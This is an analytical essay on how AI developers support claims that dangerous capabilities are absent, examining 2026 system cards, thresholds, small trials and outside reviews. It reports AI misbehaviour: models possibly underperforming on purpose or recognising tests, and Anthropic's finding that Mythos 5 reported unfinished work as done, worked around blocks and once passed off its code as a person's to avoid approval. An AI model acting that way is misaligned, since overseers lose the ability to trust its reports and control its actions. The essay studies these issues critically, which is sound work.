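| Expert judgement | Whatever the experts believed beforehand | How often such judgements are wrong |

Developers now have fewer grounds for writing that a capability is "ruled out". Anthropic used to give each new model a set of automated research tasks as "rule-out" tests, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up AI research much. Its June 2026 card covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic reported there that the model beat the top human threshold on every task except writing a compiler, where it passed 85.3% of the harder checks and the threshold was 90%. Anthropic wrote that the tasks therefore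 no longer provide evidence that the model falls short of the company's risk thresholds.

### Meta in 2024 and 2026

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models described a trial in which pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, either with the internet alone or with the model as well. Meta found no significant uplift and concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk. It treated a failure to detect uplift as evidence of safety, even though anyone could download the models and Meta could not have added safeguards later if the trial had missed something.

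Under its 2024 approach, Meta would have waited for a significant result in a human trial before acting, but by 2026 strong scores on written tests were enough. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, rated the model "high risk" before safeguards because the company was "unable to rule out the possibility that public deployments could materially contribute" to its chemical and biological threat scenarios. One piece of evidence was Muse Spark's score of 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. The average expert scores 22.1%, according to Anthropic's card.

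Meta released the model with safeguards and rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". That rating is an absence claim about the product, so it depends on how well the safeguards work. The deployed system refused 98.0% of requests in one biology benchmark. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, someone who tried 35 times would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one answer. Meta says it also monitors for persistent misuse, which is the right precaution against repeated attempts.

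Meta rated Muse Spark as moderate or lower for hacking, even without special safeguards, citing a "substantial gap" between the model's abilities and the thresholds in Meta's framework. It illustrated the gap with other companies' scores. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, Muse Spark solved 65.4% at the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic used only 37 of the challenges, but Opus 4.6 would have scored 86% even if it had failed the other three.

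Muse Spark is therefore clearly weaker than Opus 4.6 on this test, but that is reassuring only if Opus 4.6 was itself safe, or if a model needs far more than Opus 4.6's abilities to be dangerous. Meta also reported a score of zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten longer scenarios built by the security firm Irregular, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had averaged 11%. If Meta ran each scenario once, a model as good as GPT-5.4 would score zero about 31% of the time.

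Meta did not find sufficient evidence that Muse Spark deliberately underperformed on dangerous-capability tests. It added that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

### How refusals change a score

A model can score below a threshold because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to answer. OpenAI showed how much refusals can affect scores when it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that has the same weights (the numbers that training produces) as its flagship GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports the results of a test of hazardous biological knowledge that OpenAI developed with Gryphon Scientific.

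| Version and scoring | Share refused | Score | Against the 80% mark for "High" capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as wrong | 29.2% | 63.3% | Below |
| GPT-Rosalind-6, refusals counted as wrong | 9.4% | 78.3% | Just below |
| GPT-Rosalind-6, refusals counted as correct | 9.4% | 85.0% | Above |

Because the weights are the same, a reader who saw only the 63.3% would underestimate the underlying model's knowledge by at least 15 points. OpenAI used the 85.0% score to decide whether the model had reached the threshold. This is the cautious choice when claiming that a capability is absent, as is counting METR's cheating runs as successes. With this adjustment, the model exceeded the "High" mark on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept its High rating for biology.

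Scores can also fall for reasons that have little to do with ability. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, below the 0.80 threshold for concern, while its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had scored 0.81. Anthropic did not treat the drop as a real loss of ability because it found that the new model's answers were shorter and skipped small steps that earned points. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on another virology task.

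### Google's reports

Google DeepMind's safety framework sets an alert threshold below each "critical capability level", so that a model should get closer study before it becomes dangerous. The gap between the two acts as a margin for noise in the test, although how much noise it covers depends on its size and on the precision of the score. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the critical levels.

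The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, described Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro as a brief overview that often mentioned a test and what Google had learned from it but withheld the result. He made the same complaint about several tests in Anthropic's 150-page system card for Opus 4.5, which he otherwise preferred. In *AI #190*, he called the safety report that Google released with Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026 "robust", but he had not yet written his review of it.

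### Claims that rest on another model

Developers often justify a claim that a capability is absent by comparing the new model with a stronger one. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, "being less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation". In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5's research abilities were comparable to those of Mythos 5. Meta similarly wrote in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* that a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer and uses several agents at once "retains the same risk thresholds as Muse Spark".

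If Mythos 5 is safely below a threshold, a weaker model is too, so Anthropic's argument about Sonnet 5 is logically sound. But it adds no evidence about the threshold. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, it may be wrong about all three models for the same reason, so three cards with the same conclusion should count as roughly one piece of evidence. The argument is also weaker when the new model is comparable to Mythos 5 rather than weaker, because a model slightly better at the relevant skill could look comparable in a noisy test.

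### From "cannot rule out" to Critical at OpenAI

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had done well enough in preliminary tests that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Critical is the top level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

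OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, and released it two days later. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that the company had strengthened its protections accordingly.

"Cannot rule out" was a useful warning in this case because OpenAI published it before settling the question. But readers cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the developer thinks the danger has a 2% or an 80% probability. Anthropic made the same kind of statement when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025. Developers could easily add a rough probability to such statements.

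The definition of Critical also leaves room for judgement, since it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra scored 100% on one test of writing exploits and 42.4% on another. Neither score directly shows whether Astra meets the definition.

Evidence that a capability is present is easier to interpret, because a single success proves that the model has the capability, whereas no number of failures can rule it out. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security researchers, and reported that it had helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

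### Significant uplift below the novel-weapons threshold

In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that it thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet it judged that the model does not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Both can be true because a model crosses CB-2 by substituting for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to making new weapons, not by exceeding a limit on uplift. A model could double an expert team's chance of success and still leave the team needing a specialist. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 probably speeds up expert teams and materially raises their chances. It also thought the model might already substitute for a world-class expert in a few areas.

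The evidence came from several small exercises.

| Exercise | People | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic biological scenario | Five teams of three | No internet-only arm described | Teams reported moderate to high uplift; every plan had critical gaps |
| Novel chemical agent | Seven PhD chemists with the model | Three with the internet only | "Significant uplift" |
| Protecting rice from an engineered disease | Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI | Specialists compared with generalists; all had the model | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

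In the biological exercise, the participants estimated the uplift themselves. All five teams' plans had critical gaps, but the rate of plans without such gaps could still be as high as 45%, by the same formula as for five failed runs on a cyber range.

"Significant" is ambiguous in the chemistry result. If Anthropic meant statistically significant, the effect must have been very large, because a comparison of seven people with three has 80% power only for a difference of about 1.9 standard deviations. If Anthropic meant that the graders thought the help was substantial, the word doesn't indicate whether chance could explain the result. Anthropic's statement about well-resourced actors has the same ambiguity. Developers could avoid it by using "significant" only for test results.

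The rice exercise was the strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote that access to Mythos 5 seemed to have nullified the advantage of specialist knowledge. This is also a claim of no difference, but here it makes the model look more dangerous. Generalist teams took the top two of six places. This would happen 20% of the time if all the teams were equally good, but only about 3% of the time if scores followed a bell curve and the specialist teams were still one standard deviation better. For so few teams, the result is fairly good evidence against a large remaining advantage for specialists.

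Nobody did the task without the model, so the result does not show that the model removed an advantage that specialists would otherwise have had. They might have had none on this task anyway. The graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, instead of 16 hours, but Anthropic didn't test that baseline.

Against this, Anthropic noted that the model rarely proposed anything reviewers considered new and showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes carrying out plans after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic also gave less weight to strong test scores because, in its experience, models do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks. Giving the scores less weight may be right, but it makes the conclusion a matter of judgement, and Anthropic acknowledged that the conclusion was much less clear than for earlier models. For the updated Mythos 5.1, Anthropic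 again concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

For known weapons, Anthropic applied the opposite presumption and wrote that it would treat Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic training unless there was compelling evidence to the contrary. If it had used the same default for novel weapons, the evidence above would probably not have been enough to clear the model. Anthropic added safeguards in both cases, including new filters on advanced biology in Fable 5, the version for general use, so the classification mattered less than it might seem.

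### Two experts and no statistic

OpenAI relied more on judgement in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the relevant passages. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to draw dangerous ideas out of GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual safeguards. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas.

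The two experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge. Their verdict therefore applies to that kind of user and is weak evidence of what an expert could get from the model with hours of careful prompting. Two experts are also too few to estimate how much experts would disagree. OpenAI could have published how many ideas the experts assessed, and how many each considered new and workable, without describing the ideas.

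In another exercise, the model tried to run several weeks of laboratory work in a simulation. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have even an indicative threshold for "concerning uplift", so a result from this test can't yet support a claim that uplift is below a concerning level.

### No twofold speed-up of Anthropic's research

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic concluded that neither condition was met. On acceleration, it wrote that "we do not observe a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of its progress. In its September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again found no sustained twofold speed-up.

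Anthropic did not measure the speed of its research directly, so this is not a measurement with a margin of 2. Its main public evidence is the Anthropic ECI, an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. The baseline is the trend among Anthropic's best models before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview jumped above that trend in April, and Mythos 5 was above it by a similar amount in June. Anthropic reasoned that the gap would have widened if AI had begun to speed up its own improvement.

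The published intervals are too wide for that comparison to settle much. Mythos Preview scored 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), a gain of 2.4 points. Since the gap to the old trend barely changed, the trend itself must have risen by about 2.4 points over the two months, and a doubled pace would have produced a gain of about 4.8. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the gain is approximately

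2.4 ± √(4.0² + 3.3²) ≈ 2.4 ± 5.2

or from −2.8 to +7.6 points. These data cannot distinguish a standstill from a tripled pace. At this level of precision, Anthropic would need to compare models about six months apart to have an 80% chance of excluding a doubling if the pace had not changed.

The true interval for the gain may be narrower than this estimate, because the models share many of the same benchmarks and some of their errors cancel out. But it could also be wider, because Anthropic computed each interval by refitting the index 100 times on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and those subsets overlap heavily. For a simple average, this method gives an interval only about half as wide as the standard one. Anthropic could resolve the question by publishing an interval for the ratio of the two slopes, which is the number its claim is about.

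The term "AI-attributable" also requires a comparison with how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Benchmark scores depend on computing power and staff as well as research. If progress would otherwise have slowed, AI could be contributing a great deal while the trend stays straight. A large increase in computing power could also make scores jump without any help from AI.

Anthropic's internal productivity measures are more direct evidence. It wrote that they show a meaningful speed-up, mostly in engineering rather than research judgement, but well short of a doubling. It publishes only some of them, citing competitive reasons for withholding the rest. "Sustained" is also undefined, so a reader can't tell whether six months of doubled progress would count.

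METR later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate uses an earlier baseline than Anthropic did and does not separate the effect of AI from other causes. But the interval contains 2, so the estimate could not support a claim that the pace of progress had less than doubled.

Anthropic based its claim that Mythos 5 cannot replace its researchers mainly on its staff's experience and on a sample of 886 everyday uses of the model. It used Claude to look for mistakes that a competent employee would not make, then grouped them. Mythos 5 stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 cases and reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't in 16. It worked around a block in nine cases, and in one of these it tried to present its code as a person's so that fewer people would have to approve it.

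These examples are persuasive evidence that the model has weaknesses, and the conclusion seems plausible. But Anthropic gave no error rate for its engineers on comparable work, so the counts do not show how far the model is from replacing them. A model that fails at 5% of tasks could still replace a lot of work if checking its results takes little effort.

### The claims side by side

The table lists the main claims. None of them includes an upper bound on the quantity it describes, although Meta's report has an appendix of confidence intervals for its scores and Anthropic gives intervals for its index.

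| Model and subject | Form | Wording | Evidence | Compared with | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, biology and chemistry (2024) | No significant difference | No significant uplift | Planning trial with pairs of people | Internet only | Subject experts |
| Muse Spark, biology and chemistry, Meta | Cannot rule out | "unable to rule out the possibility" | Written and laboratory-planning tests | Other models and a written risk scenario | Apollo Research, on whether the model recognises tests |
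| Muse Spark, hacking, Meta | Below a threshold | "substantial gap" | 40 Cybench challenges and 10 longer scenarios | Other models | Irregular |
| GPT-6 Astra, hacking, OpenAI | Cannot rule out, then Critical | "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" | Preliminary tests | Written definition | AISI, published in December |
| Mythos 5, novel weapons, Anthropic | Expert judgement | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | Red-teaming, small trials and automated tests | Written definition | Deloitte and outside graders |
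| Mythos 5, AI research, Anthropic | Below a threshold | "we do not observe a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" | Benchmark index and internal measures | Earlier trend | METR |
| Sonnet 5, AI research, Anthropic | Below a threshold | "less capable than Claude Mythos 5" | Automated tests | Mythos 5 | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, new biological threats, quoted by Turner | Expert judgement | "shows weakness in our tests" | Two experts | No stated baseline | The same two experts |

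### What outside checks found

In the summary of the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic concluded that the model remained well below its engineers and wrote that METR's testing was "consistent with this conclusion". METR's own account, quoted later in the card, is more cautious. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR wrote that it was unable to establish an upper bound. It still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because the model appeared to be on trend and Anthropic had supplied some supporting information. METR added that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

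The phrase "consistent with" is accurate but weak. METR's results were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion in the same way that a small trial with an interval from 0.65 to 3.0 is consistent with no uplift. The summary would have been fairer if it had mentioned that METR failed to find an upper bound. Anthropic did print METR's statement at length, so readers could find this.

Epoch AI argued in a 2025 review of biorisk evaluations that many public biology benchmarks saturate quickly and test knowledge more than the practical work of making a weapon, so a high score proves little about real attacks. By 2026, saturation had spread to tests of AI research. Once models pass nearly all the available tests, developers have to rely on staff experience and expert opinion, which outsiders find harder to check.

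A model's score can change when its developer corrects the test, even though the model stays the same. Anthropic discovered that its test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model had run on whatever processor was available. On a fixed processor, Mythos Preview's average speed-up rose from 42 times to 61 times, while Opus 4.5's barely changed. Infobae reports that OpenAI lowered a biology score on the Astra card from 61.6% to 59.2% because the evaluator, SecureBio, had allowed web search for Astra but not for the models it was compared with.

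Such corrections are a good sign, since they show that someone is checking. But Anthropic also corrected the Mythos 5 card's summary two weeks after publication, because the summary described the risk of the model acting against human wishes as "low" when the main text called it "very low". Readers who quote a card should therefore note its version.

Mowshowitz's reviews are less formal audits, but he compares cards over time. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* points out that OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested than it had found for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the newer model's biology scores had also fallen slightly. Mowshowitz worried that the model might be underperforming on purpose, although he stressed that this was a general worry and that he doubted the model had reached the Critical level in biology. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement,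 and he praised the company for admitting this.

### Why developers withhold detail

Developers' reasons for withholding information vary in strength. OpenAI's concern about publishing biological threat ideas is the most convincing, because a list of promising ideas could help an attacker. Anthropic withholds its productivity measures for competitive reasons, which is understandable for a company, but those measures bear directly on a safety claim. Anthropic also says it may analyse a threshold in less detail once it has put in place the safeguards that crossing the threshold would require. That is reasonable as long as the safeguards work, so a short analysis is not necessarily careless.

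None of these reasons prevents a developer from publishing the basic statistics. The number of people in each arm, the spread of their scores and the interval around the main result would not help an attacker. If a developer considers even these too sensitive, it can show the raw data to an outside reviewer who publishes the sample size, the upper bound and a verdict.

Thresholds can also change between cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for both the automation of AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. A model could fall below the June threshold but not the September one, or the reverse. Reporting results against both the old and new thresholds would help, as it would for the changed cut-off in Anthropic's planning trials.

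### Checking an absence claim

To check a claim that a capability is absent, a reader needs to know what quantity the developer measured, what it was compared with, and the largest value the data don't rule out. The reader also needs the numerical threshold and the date the developer set it. For tests with people, the reader needs the number of participants and the result in each arm. For tests of the model alone, the reader needs the number of attempts, the budget, the model version, and how the developer scored refusals, cheating and crashed runs.

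An outside review is useful only if readers know what the reviewer saw. A reviewer who reads only the finished system card can find errors in its reasoning, but would need the raw data to discover that the processor varied between runs. The developer should also state whether it could have stopped the reviewer from publishing, as OpenAI could have with METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic could make its twofold claim meet this standard with a few more sentences. For example, it could report how many times as fast its index rose over the past six months as over the two years before, give a 95% upper bound on that ratio, and confirm that it set the limit of 2 before calculating either number. It could also explain how much of any increase it attributes to AI and let METR rerun the calculation from the benchmark scores. If the upper bound came out at 2.8, as in METR's estimate, readers would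 know that a doubling was still possible.
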